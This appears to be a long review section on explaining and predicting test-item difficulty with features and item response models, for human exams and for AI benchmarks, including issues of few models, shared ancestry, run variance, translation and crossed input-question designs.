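The strictest check is to apply a model to a new test without changing its weights. Estimating a new constant is fair, since two tests may have different zero points, but estimating new weights would defeat the purpose. A weight for rare words, for example, might hold only for one publisher's questions or one age group. Translated tests are convenient for finding such limits because their content stays nearly the same. *Modelling item difficulty in several languages* (2026) is a doctoral thesis on a foreign-language reading test that about 20,000 Swiss sixth graders took. One of its aims is to find out whether features can predict difficulty across languages.

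### Construct representation

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson gave difficulty models a role in test validation, which means showing that a test measures what its makers intend. Validation usually relied on correlations, such as those between scores on a reading test and school grades or scores on other reading tests. Embretson called this kind of evidence nomothetic span and distinguished it from construct representation, which concerns the mental processes people use to answer the items. To study construct representation, researchers start with a theory of these processes, code how heavily each item draws on each one, and check whether the codes predict the items' difficulty.

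A feature that explains much of the difficulty of a test's questions can show that the test measures the wrong skill. Suppose a reading test is meant to measure inference. It would be evidence for this interpretation if questions became harder as the passage left more of the answer unstated. But if rare words in the answer options are the best predictor of difficulty, the test is largely a vocabulary test, even though its scores could still correlate well with school grades.

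Embretson and Wetzel (1987), in *Component latent trait models for paragraph comprehension tests*, applied this approach to questions about short paragraphs. They distinguished two stages of processing: building a mental representation of the text and deciding on an answer. Using the LLTM, they compared several older accounts of difficulty. One was based on the text's propositions (the elementary statements it makes), another used word frequency and counts of surface features, and another classified questions by level. They also built new models that combined these features, and found that predicting difficulty well required broad coverage of both stages. Difficulty depended on how readers had to match information in the passage to the answer options, and on whether the question and options contained rare words.

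They also concluded that the two stages draw on different abilities. If so, a single reading score mixes those abilities, and two people can get the same score for different reasons. Adding questions with closely competing options would then change what the score measures, even if the passages stayed the same.

Gorin and Embretson (2006), in *Item Difficulty Modeling of Paragraph Comprehension Items*, found a different balance in the GRE. Text and decision features together explained a significant amount of the variance in difficulty, but only the decision features made a significant contribution of their own. GRE passages may still affect difficulty. They may all be fairly demanding, and a feature that barely varies cannot explain why some items are harder than others. The relative importance of text and question in one reading test is a poor guide to their importance in another.

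Explanations tend to look better when researchers write the items to fit a theory. Loe and colleagues did this with number series, and their predicted difficulties accounted for 69% of the variance. But a study of ordinary school questions did even better. As Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) describe in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Razavi and Powers had a language model rate 5,170 mathematics and reading questions on features from expert focus groups, 20 for mathematics and 13 for reading. According to Peters and colleagues, the mathematics features included the use of visuals and multi-step reasoning. Models built from decision trees then predicted difficulty from the ratings, with correlations as high as 0.87, or about 76% of the variance.

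The questions ranged from kindergarten to fifth grade, which may have made their difficulty much easier to predict. If all grades share one difficulty scale, features that only reflect a question's grade can explain much of the variance without explaining why one fifth-grade question is harder than another. Comparison with a baseline that uses only grade would show how much the features add.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

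The review by Peters and colleagues covers 46 analyses of large-scale tests. Seventeen report a correlation between predicted and real difficulty, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.87 and averages 0.55. Thirteen report R², which ranges from 0.21 to 0.79 and averages 0.48. These averages probably overstate how well a model would do on a new test, because Peters and colleagues took the best value of each measure from each analysis, even if the values came from different models. They also warn against comparing results across studies. An RMSE of 0.165 in the proportion of correct answers, which can only range from 0 to 1, does not necessarily indicate a more accurate model than an RMSE of 0.354 in logits.

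Eleven of the 46 analyses use the same 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). These questions were used in a 2024 competition at BEA, a workshop on language technology in education. Competitors trained their systems on 466 questions and predicted the difficulty of the other 201. Predicting the average difficulty for every question gave a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.311. The winning system's RMSE was 0.299, so it explained only about 8% of the variance in difficulty.

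Many other entries did no better than the average, or only slightly better. In *Large Language Model-based Pipeline for Item Difficulty and Response Time Estimation*, Veeramani, Thapa and colleagues (2024) had language models judge how hard it was to link the case description to the answer options. Two of their three versions had an RMSE of 0.308, and the third, at 0.329, was worse than the baseline. Another team, whose results Peters and colleagues report, applied linear regression to the 768 numbers a neural network uses to represent a question. Its RMSE was 0.614, about twice the baseline's. With 768 features and only 466 training questions, a regression can fit the training data perfectly but predict new questions very poorly. The same method with a small set of linguistic features had an RMSE of 0.302.

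Getting more training data is expensive when the difficulties have to come from people's answers. Netík and Martinková collected almost 30,000 reading questions from English exams in China, but only 787 had Rasch difficulties from human responses. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimate the difficulty of the others, showing it 20 questions with known difficulties each time. On the 787 questions, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human-based difficulties.

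Netík and Martinková then trained a smaller neural network to predict Gemini's difficulty estimates from the text. It explained 28% of the variance (R²) in those estimates with about 800 training questions and 40% with about 23,000. They also tried a component-wise version, which processes the passage, question and answer options separately, then combines the results. This made no detectable difference to R². It ranked the items slightly better with 800 training questions, but that advantage disappeared with more data. A network that reads everything together can interpret the passage in light of the question, which the component-wise version cannot do. Netík and Martinková think such a network already picks up the item's structure by itself. Training the network to answer the questions as well as predict their difficulty raised R² from 28% to 30% with 800 questions.

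All these percentages measure how well one AI model predicts another's difficulty estimates. A network that reproduced Gemini's estimates perfectly would still have a correlation of only 0.48 with human difficulty. Netík and Martinková calculate that their best network, which had a correlation of 0.645 with Gemini's estimates, would have a correlation of about 0.31 with human difficulty. When they trained the same kind of network directly on the 787 human-based difficulties, the correlation on held-out questions was 0.21, explaining roughly 4% of the variance.

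How accurately these models predict difficulty depends heavily on the item format. For items in which test takers fill in missing words, Netík and Martinková cite predictions that correlate at 0.90 with measured difficulty. Reading questions are harder to predict because their difficulty depends on how the passage, question and options fit together. Some causes of difficulty also can't be detected from the wording, including an item's position in the test, its layout and the strategies people use to guess.

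### Why length and readability explain so little

Length and readability are among the easiest features to compute, but their correlations with difficulty may largely reflect school grade. In the data of Schneider and colleagues, difficulty has a correlation of 0.33 with the number of words in the passage and 0.30 with its Lexile score, a readability measure based on sentence length and word frequency. Lexile scores, however, have a correlation of 0.90 with grade. When Schneider and colleagues replaced grade with word count and two readability measures, R² on held-out items rose only from 34% to 37%. They cite an earlier study in which text complexity explained just 1% of the variance within single grades.

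Part of the reason is that publishers choose passages to suit the grade, so passages within a grade differ little in readability. Third graders could still find a legal contract harder to read than a fable.

Features that involve the question predicted difficulty better. Subject experts had matched each item to one of three achievement levels, which run roughly from finding a basic detail to analyzing evidence from across the passage. Each step up added about 0.7 to an item's difficulty, on a scale where the items have a standard deviation of about 1. Questions in which students drag pieces of text into place were about 0.9 harder than multiple-choice questions whose other features were the same. The achievement-level result may be partly circular, though. Teachers and item writers had based the level descriptions on cut scores from the same test, so difficulty may have influenced the descriptions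 that were later used to predict it.

Surface features look even weaker on medical questions. In a 2019 study of thousands of USMLE questions, cited by Xiong and colleagues, no single feature correlated with difficulty above about 0.11, and all the features together reached 0.32. An extra sentence in a case description can make a question easier by adding a symptom that points to the right disease, or harder by suggesting a wrong one. When both happen in the same exam, the effects partly cancel, so length gets a weight near zero even though the added sentences affect difficulty.

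To look for better features, Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the 466 USMLE training questions and 370 questions from the PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants in the United States. For each one, the model also received the correct answer and the question's difficulty for real examinees. It then wrote four rubrics describing what distinguished hard questions from easy ones. None of them treated question length, the number of options or the presence of images as a major source of difficulty.

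The rubrics focused on how the clues in a question relate to the right answer and its competitors. One easy question describes chest pain that gets worse on breathing in and better on leaning forward, along with other typical signs of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. All the clues point to that diagnosis, and none of the other options fits them. In a harder question, a woman who wants a copper IUD has a history of blood clots, ectopic pregnancy, chlamydia and Wilson disease, among other conditions, and the examinee must identify which one rules out the device. The answer is Wilson disease, in which the body accumulates copper. The reasoning is short, but it depends on an uncommon fact, and several of the other conditions are more familiar warning signs in reproductive medicine.

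Giving these descriptions to language models did not make the models better at ranking questions by difficulty, though the descriptions are plausible. Xiong and colleagues had 12 models rate held-out questions with and without the rubrics. Without a rubric, Opus 5's ratings had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE. With the rubrics it had written itself, the correlations fell to 0.436 and 0.476. All five commercial models ranked the questions worse with a rubric on both exams, some only slightly. The rubrics did help most of these models sort questions into five broad bands of difficulty, probably because models without a rubric rarely rated anything as extremely hard.

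Without the unguided ratings as a baseline, a correlation of 0.436 would have looked like good evidence for the rubric, since the winner of the 2024 competition reached only about 0.25 on the same 201 questions. Those questions had been public for two years, so the newer models may have seen them in training. But that is unlikely to fully explain the higher correlation, because the same models did at least as well on the PANCE questions, which the examining body supplied for the study.

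Reading the rubrics may have added nothing because Opus 5 already used most of what it put into them. The rubrics may also leave out finer details that the model uses when it judges a question directly. Uncommon facts are more prominent in the PANCE rubrics, while the USMLE rubrics put more weight on combining several clues, so a feature that works well on one exam may be less useful on the other. Medical experts have not yet evaluated the rubrics, and showing that a misleading clue makes a question harder would require an experiment that removes the clue.

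## What changes when the test takers are language models?

A school test may have 20,000 students and 50 questions. AI benchmarks tend to have the reverse, with perhaps 50 models and thousands of questions. Many models also descend from the same few systems, a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and the strongest models answer almost every question correctly. Each of these differences can distort the estimated difficulties and the feature weights that researchers derive from them.

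### Few models, many items

The precision of a difficulty estimate depends mainly on how many models attempted the item. With N models, the standard error is at least about 2/√N logits, which is 0.37 for 30 models and 0.06 for 1,000. Even large collections tend to have far more items than models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions.

Adding items improves the estimates of test takers' abilities but does little to improve the estimate of any single item's difficulty. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), the test takers are language models that grade students' short answers, and the items are the answers. In a check against known values, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.999 with the true ones, while the estimated difficulties correlated at only 0.90 and were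 typically off by half a logit.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied such problems in 18,000 simulation conditions. They used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to generate artificial response matrices under three item response models, then compared four estimation methods. The two classical methods were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values. The other two were variational inference, an approximation that needs less computation, and a neural network with separate branches for AI models and items. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when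 there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

Estimating an item's difficulty well requires test takers whose abilities are near that difficulty. Suppose 15 small models have an ability of −4 and 15 large ones have an ability of 4. On an item with difficulty −1 and an item with difficulty 1, almost all the large models would answer correctly and almost all the small ones would fail. The expected totals for the two items would differ by only about one correct response out of 30, so the estimated difference in their difficulty would depend heavily on the estimation method's assumptions.

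Jiang and colleagues found that responses from 30 test takers give poor estimates of item parameters, a result Bulut (2026) cites in *Model or Scaffold?*. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate responses from their fitted model and check whether refitting the model recovers the original parameters. Bulut ran a check of this kind on simulated leaderboards with 27 or 54 runs of coding agents, and the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

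That result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the simulated responses followed the Rasch model exactly, with normally distributed abilities, and the difficulties were so widely spread that errors of 0.3 or 0.4 logits barely changed their order. A 2PL model would have to estimate a discrimination parameter for every item from the same few responses.

Errors in the difficulty estimates do little harm to the feature weights, as long as the errors are unrelated to the features. If the item residuals have a standard deviation of 1 logit, estimating difficulty from about 20 models adds an independent measurement error of 0.45 logits, which raises the total standard deviation to only 1.1. The standard errors of the weights grow by about 10%, and using more items can make up for that.

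### Models with common ancestors

Suppose 10 of 30 models are fine-tuned versions of one base model trained on few charts. All 10 are likely to fail chart items, so every chart item looks harder. Adding a thousand chart items would not correct this, because the same 10 models would fail many of those too.

The number of independent models therefore limits how precisely a feature's weight can be estimated, as does the number of items. If the weight varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, its average over 100 unrelated models has a standard error of 0.05. If the 100 models are near copies of five unrelated models, the standard error is about 0.22, however many items there are.

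*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* treats the redundancy among its 1,000 models as harmless for item parameters, though it also reports model statistics with the duplicates removed. Treating the redundancy as harmless seems reasonable if the aim is to describe the leaderboard as it stands, but it means that a base model with a hundred derivatives counts a hundred times in the difficulty estimates. In *RIDE*, difficulties estimated from 11 Qwen models had a rank correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, compared with 0.34 for all 35 models. Using fewer models may explain some of that gap.

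Family differences also persist among models of equal estimated ability, a pattern called differential item functioning (DIF). Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, analyzed answers to five benchmarks by models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They split the models into two halves, keeping each owner's models together (the owner is the person or company that published them). In each half, they adjusted for ability on several dimensions and estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family. The median correlation between the two halves' estimates was 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. These family effects could easily come from inheritance, since both halves contain descendants of the same base models.

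The effects were large enough to change close rankings on four of the five benchmarks. Zheng and Yang rescored the models on the half of the items that depended least on model family. Among pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point, 31% to 47% changed order. When the models were rescored on random halves instead, only 11% to 25% of these pairs did.

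They also tested whether the items' content could explain the family effects. Two language models labeled 250 items with strong effects and 250 matched controls on ten yes-or-no features, without being told which items were which. None of the features reliably distinguished the two groups. Finer features might, and no human experts checked the labels, but an explanatory model with those ten features would have left most of this DIF in its residuals.

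### Different answers on different runs

A student usually takes a test once. Evaluators can run a model again, and it may fail an item it passed before. As Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, point out, this can happen with an identical prompt even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. They treat every score as a random draw:

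P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/σ)), where x = aθ + b

Here b is an item's easiness, and σ controls how random the answers are. Qu and colleagues compare σ to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Doubling σ halves every effect in logits, so a feature that adds 1 logit of difficulty at σ = 1 adds 0.5 at σ = 2. One answer per item is not enough to estimate σ, because halving every a and b would change the probabilities in the same way as doubling σ. Feature weights from runs at different temperatures might therefore differ even if the same features matter. The comparison is loose for long answers, though, where success depends on thousands of word choices.

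Their main contribution is a faster estimation method. On six leaderboard benchmarks with 2,211 models, it was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative. The standard program, mirt, failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items, so having thousands of models doesn't solve every estimation problem. The analysis doesn't measure how much scores vary from run to run, which would require repeated answers.

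To see why repeated runs matter, suppose 20 models attempt two items once each, and ten models succeed on each item. On item A, ten of the models would always succeed and the other ten would always fail, while on item B every model has an even chance. Both items get the same estimated difficulty, but on a second run item A's total would stay at ten and item B's would typically change by a few successes, which could shift its estimated difficulty by half a logit or more.

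Some evaluations do collect repeats. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, has five attempts per task, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the 2PL model to repeated answers and simulates five per model and item. Repeats can distinguish item A from item B, but they don't add test takers. Running 20 models five times each on item A produces 100 scores that contain no more information about its difficulty than the first 20. An analysis that treats all 100 as independent will underestimate its standard errors unless it includes a residual for each model-item pair.

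### Items that nearly every model passes or fails

Difficulty estimates are imprecise for items that almost every model passes, and testing more models only partly reduces the problem. If 98 of 100 models of similar ability pass an item, the standard error of its difficulty estimate is still 0.71 logits. On a benchmark that strong models have almost solved, the ranking of items by difficulty may therefore be mostly noise, even with a large response matrix.

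At the other end of the scale, 27 of the 500 tasks in Bulut's SWE-bench Verified data went unsolved in all 166 runs. These tasks also have no finite Rasch difficulty, and a feature that occurred only in them would have no finite weight, only a lower bound.

Some recorded failures are also bookkeeping errors. Bulut dropped a Gemini 3 Pro run because its task-level file marked every task as unsolved, even though the run's reported success rate was 69.6%. A second run had a similar fault. Such errors are easy to miss because only 41 of the 168 original runs had a reported success rate to check the files against.

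Extreme 2PL difficulties are also hard to interpret. The estimates in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* range from −5.00 to 7.12, while the abilities range only from −2.02 to 3.14. An item at 7.12 might be extremely hard, or it might barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. For example, if a model of ability 0 answers a multiple-choice question correctly 25% of the time and the item's discrimination is 0.2, its 2PL difficulty is about 5.5, because the success rate rises so slowly with ability that it reaches 50% only at that level. A regression on such values would treat poor discrimination as difficulty. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can also lower an item's discrimination without making the intended task harder.

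### The same items in other languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether item parameters stay the same when the items are translated. They gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 language models the same 400 MMLU questions in seven. They fitted three item response models separately in each language: the Rasch model, the 2PL model and a three-parameter model that adds a guessing rate for each item.

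Difficulty was only moderately stable across languages, though more stable than the other parameters. Under the Rasch model, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for MMLU. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Guessing rates correlated at about 0.35 and discriminations at about 0.10, so an item that separates strong from weak models in English may do so poorly in Swahili. Estimation noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because Dhar and colleagues found strong agreement when they refitted the 2PL and three-parameter models to separate halves of the language models within one language.

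Dhar and colleagues then checked whether difficulty differed between languages only by a constant. If translation into Telugu made every problem harder by 0.8 logits, the order of the problems would stay the same. They used the items with the most stable ranks to align each language's scale with English, and found that the remaining instability came from particular items. Some mathematics problems kept almost the same rank in all 11 languages, while the ranks of others varied across most of the range. Difficulty was more stable for science and medicine than for other MMLU subjects, perhaps because their content depends less on language.

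An explanatory model with one weight for "the prompt is in Telugu" would not capture these shifts. It would need interactions between the language and other features, or a residual for each item in each language. The study included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and item difficulty may be more consistent across languages for larger models.

The instability also affects attempts to shorten benchmarks. When Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the MMLU items that were most informative under the Rasch model, they reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of held-out models almost perfectly. When they used all three parameters to choose the items, the rank correlation fell to 0.69.

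### Are items that are hard for people also hard for models?

Researchers can compare a model with people by asking it to judge how hard an item would be for people, or by having it answer the item and recording whether it fails. The low correlations in *RIDE* and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* are based on models' failures. A model might judge human difficulty well and still solve the hardest items easily, just as a teacher can.

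In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with official difficulties estimated from students' answers. The best models ordered the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated their difficulty. Ratings were worse for questions with images, but the models saw only text descriptions of the images, which may explain some of the errors. Telling a model about the students' background, such as their country, had limited and inconsistent effects.

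Arithmetic misconceptions can make such underestimates worse. Four AI systems rated the difficulty of 32 items that 770 Indonesian undergraduates had answered, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.70 with the measured difficulties. But the systems gave easy ratings to several fraction problems that were among the hardest for the students, including a division problem that only 34% answered correctly. Schools teach fractions early, so these problems look elementary, but beliefs such as "division makes a number smaller" can persist into adulthood.

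More capable models do not always judge item difficulty more accurately. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes confusing easy with hard four times as much as an error of one level. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the prompted models, at 0.578, but ConvBERT, a much smaller network trained on labeled questions, reached 0.625. All the prompted models had trouble recognizing hard items, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may call more items easy as they become more capable.

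*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of models' judgments of difficulty with their failures as test takers. The study used the USMLE and PANCE medical exams, with six open models as judges and those six and seven others as simulated examinees. The judges rated each question from 0 to 100 and also compared it with at least 40 others, saying each time which would be harder for real examinees. Comparisons predicted human difficulty better than ratings did for nearly every judge. On the training questions, the best judge's comparisons had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.42 on the USMLE and 0.44 on the PANCE, against 0.35 and 0.41 for its ratings.

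Whether a simulated examinee answered an item correctly was a weak indicator of the item's difficulty for people. Even the most informative model's right-or-wrong scores correlated with human difficulty at only 0.27 on each exam. Because these scores are coarse, Xiong and colleagues also recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, which raised the best correlations to 0.33 and 0.39 in absolute value. The most informative models were often not the largest. On the PANCE, the most informative right-or-wrong scores came from a model with only 8 billion parameters. A model that answers nearly everything correctly has few failures to compare with people's.

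Xiong and colleagues then added both kinds of information to simple item features such as length, and tested the predictions on held-out questions:

| Information used | Rank correlation, USMLE | Rank correlation, PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| With the models' own answers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| With comparisons by a judge | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| With both | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The last improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The answers still contain some information about human difficulty, so people and models seem to find some of the same questions hard. But the overlap is far too small to use difficulty for one as a substitute for difficulty for the other. It would also be a mistake to treat a model's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty as a measurement of how hard it is for models.

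### Borrowed weights and newer models

Researchers therefore can't assume that weights estimated on people apply to models, even if item difficulties for the two groups are highly correlated overall. A rare medical term might add 0.8 logits for students and almost nothing for a language model, while a table with 300 rows might do the reverse. Other features could still keep the two sets of difficulties fairly similar.

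A direct test has people and models answer the same items. The analyst fits one regression to both sets of responses and adds an interaction between each feature and whether the test taker is an AI model. An interaction near zero, with a small standard error, supports using the same weight for both. If all the weights differ by roughly the same factor, one group's answers may simply be more random, as with σ above. A difference in randomness can't explain a feature whose weight is 0.8 for people and −0.2 for models.

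The same problem arises between generations of models. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. It first used results from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks rated by how long a human expert needs to complete them. The table gives the annual rise in success rates, in percentage points. The last column gives the rise that a Rasch model with fixed task difficulties and a single rising ability predicts for the later period.

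| Time a human expert needs | Before | After | Rasch prediction for after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Most of the apparent shift in progress from short tasks to long ones can be explained without any change in the tasks' relative difficulty. Models already passed nearly all the shortest tasks, so further gains in ability could show up only on longer ones. Success rates rose clearly faster than predicted only on the longest tasks. Even that might not be due to the models, because newer models usually ran in newer scaffolds.

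To avoid this problem, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer without a scaffold. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone. Newer models did better on the hard problems than these estimates implied, by about 0.40 logits, which is enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. If we treat the human label "hard" as a feature in an LLTM, its weight fell by about 0.4 logits from one generation of models to the next.

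That is the most direct evidence here that weights drift, but it isn't conclusive. The 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.60 logits when it accounts for the choice of models, but it includes zero when it accounts for the choice of developers, of which there are only 11. Excluding OpenAI's models lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, both before a small correction for bias. The result also assumes that hard problems discriminate as sharply as the others. The effect would disappear if they discriminated about a fifth more sharply, although Meng and colleagues estimate that they discriminate less sharply, which would make the effect larger.

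The label "hard" also combines everything that makes a contest problem difficult, so we can't tell from the estimate whether longer solutions, unfamiliar algorithms or something else came to matter less. The panel includes o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the weights may have changed again. Predictors trained on AI responses can also go out of date, since they learn what was hard for the models that supplied the answers.

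Checking for drift takes planning, because old and new models need enough items in common. In one LiveCodeBench matrix that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, older models had attempted only 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems. Developers have withdrawn the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can run them on a new benchmark. The number of attempts can also differ. In the panel of Meng and colleagues, most older models had ten attempts per problem, while reasoning models had one. In their simulations, weighting each result by its number of attempts recovered a known effect, but ignoring that number gave estimates that were too low.

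## Can difficulty from the input be separated from difficulty from the question?

A difficulty model that gives the feature "the table has 300 rows" a single weight assumes that a long table makes every question about it harder by the same amount. That is doubtful. Looking up the price of one product may be only slightly harder in 300 rows than in 10, while finding the median price may be much harder. To test the assumption, researchers can split each item's difficulty into parts:

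difficulty = constant + input effect + query effect + interaction + residual

The input effect is how much harder an input makes items on average, across all the types of question in the test. The query effect is how much harder a type of question makes items on average, across all the inputs. The interaction is what a particular combination of input and question type adds beyond those two averages, and the residual is whatever is peculiar to one item, such as an ambiguous phrase. If the interactions are small, we can say, for example, that an item's document adds 1 logit to its difficulty and its question adds 2. If they are large, the amount a document adds depends on which question is asked about it.

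### Crossing inputs with questions

Most benchmarks pair each input with one question of its own. A hard item's difficulty could then come from either the input or the question, and collecting responses from more models can't show which. This is again the problem of identical columns in the Q-matrix.

Separating the two kinds of difficulty requires a "crossed" design, in which each input gets several questions and the same kinds of question recur across inputs. If every input had its own kinds of question, an input whose items are hard on average might simply have received harder questions.

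Verma and Fan (2025), in *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations*, gave American adults items from five tests of chart reading. At one extreme, a test has 60 questions on 60 charts. At the other, a test from 1980 asks the same eight questions about each of four displays of data (a line chart, a bar chart, a radial plot and a table), which makes 32 items. *Beyond Literacy* also has 32 items, with four questions on each of eight visualizations.

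A crossed design with one item per combination still can't separate the interaction from the residual. If the only question about the median of a long table turns out to be unusually hard, the cause could be the combination or a badly worded question. Researchers need at least two items per combination, such as two different median questions about tables of the same length. In the regression software described earlier, the model would be roughly:

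`success ~ length * query + (1 | model) + (1 | document) + (1 | item)`

The asterisk makes the program estimate the effect of length, the effect of the query and their interaction. The document term accounts for questions that share a text.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a benchmark crosses short and long documents with two kinds of question. A lookup question asks for one fact, and an aggregation question asks for a total over the whole document. The difficulties, in logits, are invented:

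| | Short document | Long document | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Aggregation | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The longer document adds 1.0 logit to lookup and 2.5 to aggregation, so the interaction is 1.5. A model without an interaction has to use the average effects, which are 1.75 for length and 2.25 for aggregation. Its best predictions for the shorter and longer documents are −1.375 and 0.375 for lookup, and 0.875 and 2.625 for aggregation. Each is off by 0.375.

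Despite those errors, the additive model explains 94% of the variance among the four difficulties, which would be an excellent result in a real study. But length matters two and a half times as much for one question as for the other, so a high R² is poor evidence that the interaction is small.

Because of the interaction, how much of the hardest item's difficulty we attribute to the input also depends on whether we change the input or the question first. A long aggregation item is 4 logits harder than a short lookup item. The input accounts for 1 of those logits if we lengthen the document first, and 2.5 if we change the question first. Averaging the two gives 1.75, but this is only a convention for dividing up difficulty that the two changes produce together.

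The error is much larger when a combination is missing. If the benchmark had no long aggregation items, an additive model would fit the other three cells perfectly and predict a difficulty of 1.5 for the missing one, when the true difficulty is 3.0. An AI model with ability 2.0 would have a predicted success rate of 62% on those items and a real one of 27%.

### Charts that are hard for one question and easy for another

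Charts allow a direct test because a program can draw similar data in many ways. *EncQA* (Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues, 2025) crossed six visual encodings (ways of showing data, such as position, length or area) with eight tasks. Four of the 48 combinations make no sense, and the other 44 have 25 to 100 questions each. The table shows accuracy on two encodings and two tasks for the four models with complete results.

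| | Read a value: position | Read a value: area | Compare averages: position | Compare averages: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| InternVL2-26B | 48% | 10% | 68% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 72% | 12% | 64% | 100% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 60% | 8% | 68% | 100% |

Reading a value is much harder for a model when the chart shows it by area rather than position, probably because the model must judge the size of a circle or square against a legend. But area is easier than position when the model has to say which of two charts has the higher average. An additive model of item difficulty can't produce this reversal, because it adds the same amount of difficulty for area in every task.

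A reversal is stronger evidence of interaction than the pattern in the invented example, where the longer document is harder for both questions. Stretching or compressing the difficulty scale could remove the interaction in that example, but it couldn't remove a reversal, because it doesn't change which of two items is harder. The tasks in *EncQA* differ in format, since reading a value requires a number within 5% of the truth and comparing averages requires a choice between two charts. That could explain why one task is easier overall, but not why the order of the encodings reverses.

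These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may not have the same weaknesses. Some cells also average over items that differ greatly in difficulty. When the task was to find an outlier among counts of shapes or colors, several models had an accuracy of about 50%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these models were right nearly every time when the outlier had fewer marks than the rest and wrong nearly every time when it had more. A feature for the direction of the outlier would explain far more of the variation in accuracy there than the encoding or the task.

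People's results on ordinary chart tests suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In Verma and Fan's data, the type of task explained only about 3% of the variance in performance. Adding the type of graph and the test an item came from raised this to 13%. The item averages were reliable enough that a perfect set of features could have explained about 91%, so measurement error was not the obstacle. An interaction between graph and task might account for some of the gap, but Verma and Fan had to leave it out because some graph types never appeared with some tasks.

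Verma and Fan had 60 pairs of items that asked the same question, once with a table and once with a chart. On average the two formats were about equally difficult, but individual pairs differed substantially. Some were harder with the table and others with the chart. Some of that spread is noise, since each item had only 80 to 92 responses. They think it more plausible that the effect of the format depends on the question than that the format doesn't matter.

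### Withholding the image or the text

Instead of changing the chart, an evaluator can remove it. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, gave models each multiple-choice question in four formats: with the image and text, with the image alone, with the text alone, and with neither. In the last format, only the instructions and answer options remain. The difficulty of an item then depends on the format:

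b = b_base − s_image b_image − s_text b_text − s_image s_text b_cross

Here s_image is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if it doesn't, and s_text works the same way for the text. If an item has a base difficulty of 4, an image part of 0.5, a text part of 1 and a cross-modal part of 2, its difficulty is 4 with neither, 3.5 with only the image, 3 with only the text and 0.5 with both. The cross-modal part is an interaction that Uebayashi and colleagues call "cross-modal difficulty", but a high value means that having both sources makes the item much easier than either source alone would suggest.

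Ability is the sum of the same four parts, so a model can be good with text and poor at combining text with images. Discrimination also varies with the format. The 2PL formula then gives the chance of success. A second version replaces the single ability scale with several dimensions.

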